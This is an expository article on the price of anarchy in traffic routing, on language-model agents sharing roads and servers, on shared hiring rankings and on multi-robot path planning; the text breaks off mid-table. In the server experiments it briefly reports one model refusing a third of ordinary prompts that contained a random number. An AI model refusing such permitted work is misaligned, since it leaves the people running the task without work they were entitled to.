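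Neither benchmark is the social optimum. Take Pigou's roads again, with a short road that takes (1 + x)/2 hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. At equilibrium everyone takes the short road and needs 60 minutes. A route planner would also give 60 minutes for current traffic, because no single driver could do better, so the ratio on the Tuesday benchmark would be 1. On the Sunday benchmark it would be 2, since the short road takes 30 minutes when empty. The price of anarchy is 8/7, or about 1.14. The Sunday benchmark therefore gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy, since no plan can make a whole morning's traffic faster than traffic on nearly empty roads. The Tuesday benchmark mainly measures how much longer drivers take than they would on their own quickest routes.

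That distance was considerable. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who travelled from the same neighbourhood to the same school at about the same time and by the same means of transport. Those who were not the fastest in their group typically took nearly five minutes longer than the fastest. Some may have preferred a cheaper route or a shared ride, and some of the difference is sensor error. A good map could save part of the remaining time without anyone making a sacrifice, so that part is not a loss from selfishness.

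The same commuters' route choices give a reason to expect real ratios below the textbook limits. On Pigou's original roads, the short road takes no time when empty, so the long road is infinitely longer by comparison. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) found that close to 80% of the Singapore commuters used only routes that would take at most twice as long as the shortest one if the roads were empty. If all drivers limit themselves in this way, the worst case for degree-4 delays falls from 2.15 to 1.70, or to 1.37 if the alternative routes share no roads. For linear delays it falls from 1.33 to 1.21, or to 1.14 for separate routes, which is the ratio in the modified example above.

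### Light traffic, heavy traffic and the hours between

A city has no single price of anarchy, because the ratio changes with the amount of traffic. The table shows the ratio for Pigou's original roads. A traffic volume of 1 is the number of drivers in the original example, and the travel time on the short road, in hours, equals the volume of traffic on it.

| Traffic volume | Average trip, selfish | Average trip, planned | Price of anarchy |
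|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 45 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.13 |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 52.5 minutes | 1.14 |
| 10 | 60 minutes | 58.5 minutes | 1.03 |

In light traffic, everyone takes the short road with or without a planner. In very heavy traffic, nearly everyone has to take the long road either way, and the planner can only reroute the few who fit on the short one.

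More generally, suppose each road takes ax + b hours when it carries traffic x. Selfish drivers spread out until ax + b is the same on every route in use. A planner also counts the delay each driver causes others, so the planner equalises 2ax + b. When traffic is light, travel time depends mostly on the fixed part b, so drivers and planner choose the same routes. When traffic is very heavy, b hardly matters, and they again choose the same routes because equalising ax also equalises 2ax. Their choices differ only when the fixed and variable parts are of similar size.

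*When is selfish routing bad?* proves that this holds far beyond linear delays. If all delays are polynomials, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, for any network layout and any number of starting points and destinations. Some condition on the delays is necessary, because the paper also constructs three parallel roads where the price of anarchy stays clearly above 1 at every volume of traffic. Delay on these roads never stops alternating between faster and slower growth as traffic increases. The heavy-traffic result also doesn't apply to a queue with a fixed capacity, where the price of anarchy rises as the queue fills up.

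A coordinator of road traffic can therefore help most at intermediate volumes, and whether rush hour falls in that range depends on the city. For a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, *When is selfish routing bad?* reports a ratio of exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. The ratio then rises and falls again, and at the median volume of about 360,000 trips an hour it is only 1.005, so a perfect planner would save half a percent. In Youn and colleagues' model of Boston, however, the ratio peaked at a realistic volume.

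Between the extremes, the ratio bends sharply wherever drivers or the planner start or stop using a route. On Pigou's roads, the planner starts using the long road at a volume of 0.5 and selfish drivers start at 1, where the ratio peaks. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, proved that with linear delays, the drivers' choice of routes always changes at exactly twice the volumes at which the planner's does. They also showed that, as long as the drivers' and the planner's routes stay the same, the ratio is highest at the edge of that range of traffic. An estimate for one hour may therefore be a poor guide to the next, and a coordinator tuned to one pattern of trips could gain much less under another.

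### What central routing could save in five cities

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated the gap for whole cities instead of single trips. They used mobile phone records to work out who travels where in the morning peak, assigned those trips to the road network, and calculated the average commute at equilibrium and at the optimum. The last column is the equilibrium average divided by the optimal average.

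| City | Empty roads | Equilibrium | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 minutes | 34.7 minutes | 32.1 minutes | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 minutes | 33.6 minutes | 31.0 minutes | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 26.2 minutes | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 minutes | 30.4 minutes | 28.3 minutes | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 18.2 minutes | 1.06 |

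Perfect routing would save the average commuter between 1.1 and 2.6 minutes, or 16% to 28% of the time lost to congestion. Most of the loss comes from the number of cars and would remain under any routing plan. Çolak and colleagues note that the saving is smaller than the ordinary variation caused by weather, events and traffic lights, so most drivers would not notice it. They contrast it with an earlier finding that a well-targeted cut of 1% in the number of trips can reduce travel times by 18%. This favours measures that reduce traffic, such as New York's congestion charge, over measures that only redirect it.

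The Boston ratio of 1.05 is much lower than the other two. It covers all commuting trips in a metropolitan area of 4.5 million people, including many on roads with little congestion, whereas 1.30 is the peak for a single trip and 1.5 is for highways in the evening rush. The Boston ratio is the most relevant to a coordinator of a whole city's traffic. It may still be too high, because the model's travel times were generally longer than those of an online map service. Çolak and colleagues take this as a sign that real drivers are already between the equilibrium and the optimum.

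Drivers can achieve much of the saving without fully obeying a plan. The researchers let each driver's route depend partly on the delay it causes others, and found that even a small weight on that delay achieves a large part of the possible saving in all five cities. On Pigou's roads, a weight of 10% achieves a third of the possible saving. A small weight also spares individual drivers the longest detours. On one trip from central San Francisco to the airport, the selfish route takes 20 minutes, the socially optimal route 25, and a compromise 22. More drivers would gain than lose, and some would save ten minutes, but those who lose would have to accept longer routes.

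These savings also assume that someone can calculate the plan in time. The calculation is easy if traffic is treated as smoothly divisible. It is harder for a service that gives every vehicle its own route, as Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) explain in *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing*. Such a service must respect turn restrictions, assign whole vehicles and answer within seconds, but the calculation takes too long on a full city network. The researchers use a neural network to pick the most promising roads for each group of vehicles, so that an ordinary optimisation program can find routes on this smaller network in ten seconds. In tests on road networks from Prague, London, New York and Sydney, this method came closer than earlier shortcuts to the program's 30-second result on the full network. That result is also an approximation, so a planner in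 daily use would fall somewhat short of the optimum in the table.

### The ten-city experiment

The most direct test of central advice was an experiment Google ran on roads in ten large US cities over six months, published in *Nature Cities* in 2026. As Arora and Kreidieh describe it, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city and made Google Maps rate them as worse than they were. When a trip would normally have used one of these segments, the app now preferred another route if it took a similar time on similar roads. This changed the recommendation for under 2% of the observed trips.

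Google applied the change to a whole city at once and alternated it with normal routing from day to day. Rerouting a car also helps the cars that stay on the original route. If Google had instead rerouted randomly chosen trips on the same day, drivers in the comparison group would also have had emptier roads, and the comparison would have understated the benefit.

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. A detour can move a jam elsewhere, so the change across all the segments that gained or lost traffic matters more. Speeds on these rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, for example, the app moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, adding only a little traffic to each. Drivers who did not use the app also benefited.

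The gain for any one driver is tiny, about six seconds on a half-hour trip. But it came from advice alone, given to very few drivers, who gave up almost nothing by following it. Similarly, on Pigou's roads, the first drivers to move to the long road lose nothing, and moving just 2% of all drivers achieves 8% of the full saving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that traffic in these cities was not at the optimum, and that an adviser who sees the whole network can improve traffic without giving orders.

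The full gap between actual and optimal traffic could be much larger than 0.35%, because the app offered only detours of similar length, whereas an optimal plan also sends some drivers on clearly longer routes. The app also dealt with about 100 segments per city and aimed to relieve those segments, not to calculate the best routes for everyone. But scaling up the result in proportion to the number of drivers diverted would exaggerate the gap, because each additional driver who moves saves less time. On Pigou's roads, diverting 2% of the drivers saves about 2% of the time, yet diverting 50% saves only 25%.

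Alternating days also gave drivers little chance to adapt. If the change were permanent, some drivers who do not use the app might switch to the faster highway and fill the space the advice had cleared. A trial that left the new routing on for several months in some cities and off in others could measure this effect.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

Google Maps normally looks for a good route for each driver separately. This is highly centralised, since one company's software makes the recommendations for millions of people. But each route is chosen for the individual driver's benefit, so the selfish equilibrium is the best outcome that can be expected.

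It can also do worse. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The share of drivers who followed a service ranged from 0% to 100%. The others chose roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge of the roads.

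When few drivers followed a navigation service, the number of road segments in use rose slightly. When all drivers followed one, the number fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 10% to 14% in Rome and 4% to 7% in Milan, because the services send drivers onto the same fast main roads. Combining several services made little difference, since their recommended routes overlap by about three quarters on average. Competition between navigation companies therefore does not guarantee varied routes. The random errors of drivers without an app helped to spread the traffic.

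Whether this concentration does harm depends on the roads that receive the extra cars. Cornacchia and colleagues measured carbon dioxide emissions, which the simulator calculates from each car's speed and acceleration. In heavy traffic in Milan, where the services sent cars to main roads with spare capacity, universal use of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by about a fifth. In Rome, where the main roads were already busy, emissions fell when only some drivers used a service. Beyond a certain share of drivers, they rose above the level without any navigation, by up to 2% with Google Maps and 9% with Bing Maps. The benefits of TomTom's fuel-saving option shrank in much the same way, because it too plans each trip separately.

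The simulation probably overstates the problem in one respect, because the services could not react when their own advice caused a jam. They planned routes from typical traffic for the time of day, not from live reports. Live data would let them send later drivers elsewhere, but those drivers could then crowd the alternative. Google's ten-city experiment suggests a better correction, which is for the route planner to penalize a congested road by more than the delay the individual driver would face there. The penalty works like a toll that no driver pays.

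## How AI agents behave when they share a resource

Unlike drivers, who react to the same advice in different ways, AI agents built on the same model may react almost identically, so a single message can change what they all do at once. This matters for the bounds on the price of anarchy, which assume that agents are near an equilibrium or have low regret. In several experiments, language-model agents met neither condition.

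### Two roads and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents commute between the same two places for 60 simulated days, each day taking one of two identical roads. A road took 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N agents used it, so the trip lasted 60 minutes if half of them chose that road and 100 if all did. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with its reasoning mode off. The prompt gave the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the last five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. It also asked the agent to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of each.

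| Broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all of them changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | They swung between the roads, less and less widely |
| A tip that names the less crowded road | 64 minutes | They stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip with a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% of them crowded onto one road |

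With no broadcast, the agents tended to take whichever road had been quicker the day before. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the jam moved to the second road, which now had 48 agents.

The one-sentence warning was that many drivers would see the same tip and switch to the recommended road, which might then become congested. Most agents therefore avoided that road, so it stayed nearly empty, and the next day's broadcast recommended it again with the same warning. The agents usually gave crowding or other drivers switching as a reason, although such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

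With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Few agents ever switched, and those that did usually went back the next day. None of the ten populations had left this uneven split by day 100.

In some new runs, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31. Almost every agent immediately moved to the empty road and jammed it. The swings then became smaller, and the average trip fell to around 70 minutes.

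### A price of anarchy of 1 and a loss of 58%

An even split is both the social optimum of this game and an equilibrium, with an average trip of 60 minutes. In another equilibrium, every agent tosses a coin and the average is 60.8 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1, yet the warned agents took 95 minutes, 58% more than the optimum. A coordinator could have cut their travel time by more than a third, far more than one would expect from the price of anarchy.

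The bounds for learning agents do not apply either, because they require low regret and regret here was high. An agent that had always taken the empty road would have saved more than an hour a day. Regret was also high without a broadcast, as it is whenever all drivers switch roads together every day.

Even the worst arrangement of this game, with every agent on one road, is only 67% worse than the optimum. A loss of 58% therefore doesn't show that the agents performed well, although it is well below the 150% that the 5/2 bound allows in linear congestion games.

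### People and other models on the same roads

People did much better than the GPT agents. Twelve groups of 20 people played the game for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. They averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip with the warning, about the same as if they had all chosen by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, and these habits cancelled out. Among the agents that received the warning, 98 out of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 out of 120 people.

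Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads, in 24 groups of 20 that all received the warning.

| Agents in the group | Average trip, everyone | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This kept the group average down, but most of the benefit went to the people. When 15 agents take one road and 5 people take the other, the agents travel for 80 minutes and the people for 40, and the people cannot shorten the average further by choosing differently. If customers delegated their choice of road to such agents, the customers would have the longer trips. The experiment did not test this, because the agents were not travelling for anyone.

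The warning had a weaker effect on two other models. It lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither met the researchers' criterion for locking onto one road. Even without the warning, only about a quarter of these agents took the recommended road.

Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip with the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, stuck to one road even when it received the tip alone, and took about 92 minutes. Switching to a newer model that reasons is therefore not a reliable fix.

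### How the history is presented

Language-model agents can also come very close to equilibrium. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes 40 times in a version of Braess's network, following a 2009 experiment with people. Each of the two original routes has one narrow road and one wide road. An agent on a narrow road loses 10 points for every agent using that road, including itself, while an agent on a wide road loses 210 points however many others use it. If the agents split evenly between the two routes, each loses 300 points, but when an extra link lets them use both narrow roads, all 18 do so at equilibrium and lose 360 points each.

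The researchers showed the agents past rounds in eight formats. Each prompt contained either a full transcript or a summary, with either the agent's payoffs or its regret in each round, and either its own choices or everyone's. The average number of agents on the route with the link ranged from 4.7 to 17.7 out of 18, depending only on the format. People averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms with low regret averaged just under 14. The agents came closest to equilibrium when given a summary of their own choices and regrets, and stayed furthest from it when given a full transcript of their own payoffs and everyone's choices.

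Moving closer to equilibrium can help or hurt the agents, depending on the network. In the network without the link, where the equilibrium is optimal, about 15% of the agents took the less used route when they saw transcripts, compared with about 40% when they saw summaries. Agents lose an average of 340 points each in a steady split of 3 to 15 and 304 in one of 7 to 11, so the summaries helped. In the network with the link, summaries generally lowered payoffs because they led more agents into the bad equilibrium. The price of anarchy measures outcomes at equilibrium, so whether it describes the agents depends heavily on how their prompts are written.

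### Access to a limited resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a shared resource, such as energy or computing power. In one setting, four agents share two units per round, and the system overloads if three or more request a unit. If each agent decided by tossing a coin, the system would overload in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

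Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other differences between the runs, such as the personalities they assigned to the agents, may explain part of this gap. In another setting, where three agents shared one unit, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when all three were told to be cautious and in 89% when all three were told to be optimistic.

The payoffs also encouraged overload. An agent gained a point if it made a request and the system did not overload, or if it held back and the system did. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and two units, it is an equilibrium for three agents to make requests, even though this overloads the system every time. If one of the three withdrew, the other two would be served, but it would still lose a point. In another equilibrium, each agent makes a request with a probability of about 65%, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The larger models'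 72.5% is therefore evidence of poor safety but not of play outside equilibrium. In this game, unlike the one with two roads, agents can cause frequent overloads without misjudging their own interests.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents with very small models of 124 million to 410 million parameters. The models predicted the next number in a list of past demand, without reasoning about the game, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of making a request. The paper compared five levels of sophistication. The simplest level caused the fewest overloads when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, while the two most sophisticated levels caused almost none when it could serve more than about 60% of them.

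However, Johnson calculated the results for the two simplest levels without running a model, and the simplest consists of independent coin tosses weighted to match the capacity. The higher levels mix different models, adapt to past results and form groups, but they do not use more capable models. The study is therefore better evidence for randomising when resources are scarce than for the claim in its title.

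### Capacity that nobody uses

Newer models also have trouble sharing a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two servers. The larger server failed and then recovered, after which it could process six jobs per round, while the smaller one always processed two. A status report that was two rounds old still listed the larger server as unavailable.

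Before agents can return to a server that has recovered, one of them has to discover the recovery. In a test with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the 12 remaining agents had used only the smaller server. When the instructions did not mention that the other server could recover, the agents chose the recovered server in none of 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word explanation of how its capacity could change, together with a more detailed status report, raised the share of decisions choosing that server to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku.

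Most of the agents then crowded onto the server they had discovered. In the final round, nine jobs remained, and every agent saw a correct record that the larger server had just processed a request. The two servers could complete eight jobs together. GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04 on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 6.00. These four models sent almost every request to the larger server and left the smaller one almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent more requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88.

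Sending all nine requests to the larger server is not an equilibrium. Each request has a 6 in 9 chance of success there, but an agent that switched alone to the idle server would be certain to succeed. A split of seven and two is an equilibrium and completes all eight jobs. Even if all the agents choose at random with the same equilibrium probability, they complete 7.29 jobs on average. The agents did not know how many jobs remained, but telling Luna and Haiku the number did not end the crowding.

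Crowding is harmless if the popular server has enough capacity. Luna and Haiku lost nothing when only six jobs remained or when the agents had one more round to finish.

### Why a shared ranking can cost less

Algorithmic monoculture, or reliance on one source of advice, does not always lead to losses this close to the worst case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) analyses a market in which each firm hires one candidate. Each candidate is worth the same to every firm, but the firms do not know how much. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates, for example with an algorithm that other firms also use or with its own evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that every firm may prefer the more accurate shared algorithm even when the firms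 would do better on average if they all used their own evaluators.

The new proof shows that this loss is at most a factor of 2. Let W be the total value of the candidates hired at an equilibrium and W* the best achievable total. In the best plan, each firm hires a particular candidate. At the equilibrium, other firms have already hired some of these candidates when the firm's turn comes, so together those candidates are worth at most W.

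The remaining candidates would still be available. If a firm switched alone to its source in the best plan, it would get its planned candidate or one that the source ranks higher, who is worth at least as much on average. No firm gains by switching, so the remaining candidates are also worth at most W in total, and therefore W* ≤ 2W. This smoothness argument also covers firms with low regret.

The proof requires that, for any two candidates and any positions of the others, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead of the worse one as the reverse. If a source can be biased so that the wrong order is up to 25% more likely than the right one, the limit rises from 2 to 2.56. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

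The market also differs from the experiments in that firms hire in turn, while agents on the two roads choose at the same moment. Ten firms that share one ranking therefore get the top ten candidates. If all ten made their only offer to the top candidate at the same moment, nine would hire nobody. If the agents instead set out one after another and could see how many had taken each road, each could pick the emptier one, and they would split evenly.

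The content of the advice also matters, because a forecast of what other agents will do can become false once they act on it, while a ranking of candidates stays just as accurate however many firms use it. The proof covers only agents at equilibrium or with low regret, and the warned agents were neither. It is a good reason not to fear a shared ranking when agents claim items one by one, but that reason does not hold when they all act at once on the same message.

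### Randomness, varied information and a coordinator

If each agent chose between the two roads by coin toss, most of the loss would disappear. With N agents, the average trip would take 60 + 40/N minutes, or 60.8 minutes with 50 agents. A coordinator that split the agents evenly would save less than a minute more. With two agents, however, coin tosses give an average of 80 minutes, and a coordinator would save 20.

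Randomness is less useful where exceeding a limit is dangerous. If 100 agents share 50 units and each tosses a coin to decide whether to request one, they still exceed the limit in 46% of rounds, though usually by only a few units. Requesting less often would reduce this risk but waste some capacity. A coordinator that assigns the units can avoid both problems.

Language models do not randomise reliably on their own. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models favoured some moves in rock-paper-scissors. In the paper's own method, the model names the routes to use more often, and a fixed rule shifts the probabilities towards them in steps that shrink over time. If each of two routes has a probability of 50% and the step is 10%, the favoured route rises to 55%. On three test networks, this method settled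 near equilibrium, while versions that left the whole update to the model kept fluctuating. Near equilibrium, the usual bounds on the price of anarchy become relevant again, but the method does not bring the agents any closer to the optimum than selfish drivers would be.

Another remedy is to give the agents different information. On the two roads, Ezaki and colleagues found that the average trip took 65 minutes when 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 minutes when no agents received the warning and 95 when all of them did. About 70% of the agents that see travel times choose the less crowded road, but only 4% of those that receive the warning do, so warning 30% of the agents splits the traffic almost evenly. The right mixture depends on the model, so an operator would have to retest it after every update.

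In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs in the final round when each agent had a different number, 6.00 when there were no numbers, and 5.12 when the whole group had the same number. Gemini groups also completed 7.25 with different numbers, up from 5.04 without any. Sol agents with high numbers tended to send their jobs to the smaller server. Haiku didn't use the numbers, Luna hardly used them, and Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained one.

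Explicit rules worked for some models. When the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one, Sol and Haiku followed them exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. In an earlier test, a rule that directed only agents with low numbers and let the others choose improved Haiku's result but lowered Luna's from 6.25 jobs to 5.25.

Agents that choose independently cannot reliably complete all eight jobs, because the number that pick each server varies by chance. With the best probabilities, they complete 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues propose a coordinating AI that assigns the jobs one by one and tracks the remaining capacity. They suggest comparing it with a simple scheduler that has the same information, but did not run the comparison. Either one would need accurate information. If it relied on the outdated status report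 instead of the record of the successful request, it would send nothing to the larger server and complete only two jobs.

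## Central and dispersed control of robot fleets

Researchers can test a central planner and independent robots on the same map with the same tasks, which is rarely possible with drivers. The standard test problem is multi-agent path finding. Each robot has a start and a goal on a grid, and at each time step it moves to a neighbouring square or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same square at the same time or swap squares by driving through each other. In *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) mention two common aims, which are to have the last robot arrive early and to keep the total cost for all robots low. If cost means time, the plan with the lowest total is the social optimum.

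### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with a bay beside square 3 where one robot can step aside. Robot A has to get from 1 to 5 and robot B from 5 to 1. Each shortest path takes 4 steps. After one step, A is on 2 and B is on 4, and both need square 3 next. If both keep to their shortest paths, neither can get past the other.

In the best plan, B waits one step on square 4 while A drives to square 3. A then enters the bay, B passes, and A drives on. B arrives after 5 steps and A after 6, for a total of 11. The total would be 8 if the robots could drive through each other.

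The standstill is an equilibrium, because a robot that changes only its own plan still cannot pass one that stays put. Since the robots never arrive, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The best plan is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The bad equilibrium remains even if both robots optimize only the total, as in the game with two robots guarding two sites. The robots also have to agree on which one yields, because a plan in which B uses the bay is just as good.

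### Conflict-based search

A robot on a grid has up to five options at each step, so ten robots can have nearly 10 million joint moves. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, note that finding the best joint plan is NP-hard. If any robot may take any goal, a planner can efficiently find a collision-free plan. But according to *Goal Staying Makes Sum-of-Costs Anonymous Multi-Agent Path Finding NP-Hard* (2026), minimizing the robots' total time to reach their goals is still NP-hard if they have to stay there.

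Sharon and colleagues' method, conflict-based search, avoids looking through all the joint moves:

1. Find each robot's shortest path as if it were alone.
2. Look for a collision. If there is none, the plan is finished.
3. Otherwise, make two copies of the plan. In one, ban the first robot from that square at that time. In the other, ban the second robot. Find a new path only for the robot with the new ban.
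4. Go back to step 2 with the cheapest plan so far.

In the paper's example, two mice each need three steps to reach a piece of cheese, and both paths cross the same square at step 2. The first plan takes 6 steps in total. Each of the two copies of this plan bans one mouse from that square at step 2, so that mouse waits a step and the total rises to 7. Neither copy contains a collision, so 7 is the optimum. The method always finds the optimum because every valid plan obeys at least one of the two bans, and a plan that still has collisions never takes more steps than the valid plans derived from it.

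In conflict-based search, the number of copies of the plan can double with each collision. *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid with random obstacles. It solved every problem with 10 to 30 robots, 65% of those with 40 to 60, and none with 70 to 90. The paper's own method, which mixes central and local planning, solved 98% of the largest problems. But on the smallest ones, its last robot arrived after 54.0 steps on average, against 47.6 for conflict-based search. Large fleets therefore use approximations. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) notes that approximate planners can handle thousands of robots, but their plans may be much worse than the optimum.

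### Giving way by priority

*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that plans only one step at a time. The robot with the highest priority reserves the neighbouring square that brings it closest to its goal. If a robot with lower priority is standing there, it inherits the higher priority and has to move to another square, which may mean pushing a third robot. A robot that cannot move reports this to the robot that pushed it, which then tries another square. A robot's priority rises with every step and drops when it reaches its goal, so every robot eventually has the highest priority.

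These rules need little computing and involve only robots that are close together, although a chain of pushes can become long. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) explains that the highest-priority robot can always move on if the map has a suitable shape, such as one that stays connected when any single square is removed.

The corridor does not meet this condition, and the rules fail there. If A has priority, it pushes B back to square 5, which is A's own goal and a dead end. B cannot leave, so A cannot reach its goal, and A keeps its priority forever. A planner that looks several steps ahead would have sent one of them into the bay.

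As *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out, a real robot may also have to turn on the spot before it can drive away. A square that it has agreed to vacate may then still be occupied at the next step.

### Robots that learn to coordinate

Other methods train robots to choose their own moves. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a weakness in earlier versions, using a corridor like the one above. At the critical moment, each of the two robots can go or wait. They get through if one goes and the other waits, collide if both go, and stall if both wait. Robots trained on both good solutions learned to go half the time and wait half the time. Three earlier methods, in which each robot makes its final choice separately, therefore produced a workable combination only about half the time, the same as chance.

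In the new method, DMM, each robot sees an 11 × 11 patch of the grid and exchanges messages with up to 12 neighbours. It starts with random scores for its five possible actions and sends them to its neighbours. It then picks a tentative action based on the messages it receives, raises that action's score and sends the scores again. After several rounds it takes the action with the highest score. The random start lets identical robots settle on different actions, much as random numbers helped some language models divide their jobs between two servers. In the corridor, the robots chose a workable combination 94.8% of the time after four rounds and 99.9% after twelve.

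On larger maps, DMM came close to central planning without central help. It solved every test on a simulated warehouse floor with 192 robots and 92% of the tests on city maps with 256. On four kinds of map, the median total travel time in the tests it solved was between 0.6% and 10.2% above that of a central planner, LaCAM*. LaCAM* does not necessarily find the optimum, so DMM's gap from the optimum may be larger.

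Vyaltsev and colleagues also compared six planners on 1,600 tasks with 32 to 8,000 robots.

| Planner | How it works | Tasks solved | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM, large | Learned local choices, central collision check | 1,598 | 8.3 seconds |
| DMM, small | Learned local choices, central collision check | 1,593 | 2.3 seconds |
| HMAGAT | Learned local choices, central collision check | 1,576 | 48.1 seconds |
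| LG-LaCAM | Central search | 1,569 | 5.6 seconds |
| LaGAT | Central search with a learned guide | 1,543 | 2.9 seconds |
| MAPF-LNS2 | Central planning that repairs colliding paths | 1,411 | 8.4 seconds |

The large version of DMM also produced more consistent plans than LG-LaCAM. Its total travel time averaged 1.8% above the best result from any of the six planners on the same task, compared with 21.3% for LG-LaCAM. The two planners' typical plans were almost equally good, but LG-LaCAM did much worse on some mazes and maps with narrow passages.

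The results support a division of labour in which robots propose moves and a central program blocks those that would collide. They do not show that robots without central control beat a central planner. DMM's collision check uses the positions of all the robots, as does an added rule that keeps them from returning to an earlier arrangement, and Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system centralised. The comparison also used different limits, with 600 seconds per task for the search methods and 5,000 moves for the learned methods.

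This division worked with 1,048,576 robots in a maze. All of them reached their goals in each of four tests, which took an average of 4.3 hours on four high-end graphics processors. When the robots followed priority rules alone, 11% had not arrived when the test ended. But the central part, the collision check, takes a larger share of the computing time as the maze fills up, rising from 0.3% per step with 131,072 robots to a third with a million.

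Dispersed control depends heavily on good design. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) compares planners for robots that have to cover an area while staying connected to one another. The best central planner succeeded on every map, while all but one of the decentralised planners often failed. That one had explicit rules for extending coverage and keeping the connection, and it sometimes needed fewer robots than the central planners.

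### Amazon's warehouses

In June 2025, Amazon's million robots were spread over more than 300 sites, so the average site had at most about 3,300, well within the number that the planners in the table can handle. But real robots are harder to plan for than points on a grid. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon's robotics division, notes that the most successful planning methods struggle once a model includes the robots' dynamics and physical limits.

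The paper compares four AI models that predict how warehouse robots will move over the next 60 seconds. The models were trained on records from Amazon's warehouses and tested on held-out data from seven days on seven floors.

| What the model works from | Parameters | Average position error | Error in the share of time lost to congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 97 million | 8.7 metres | 3% |
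| The floor as a network, with information passing between neighbouring points | 13 million | 10.8 metres | 14% |
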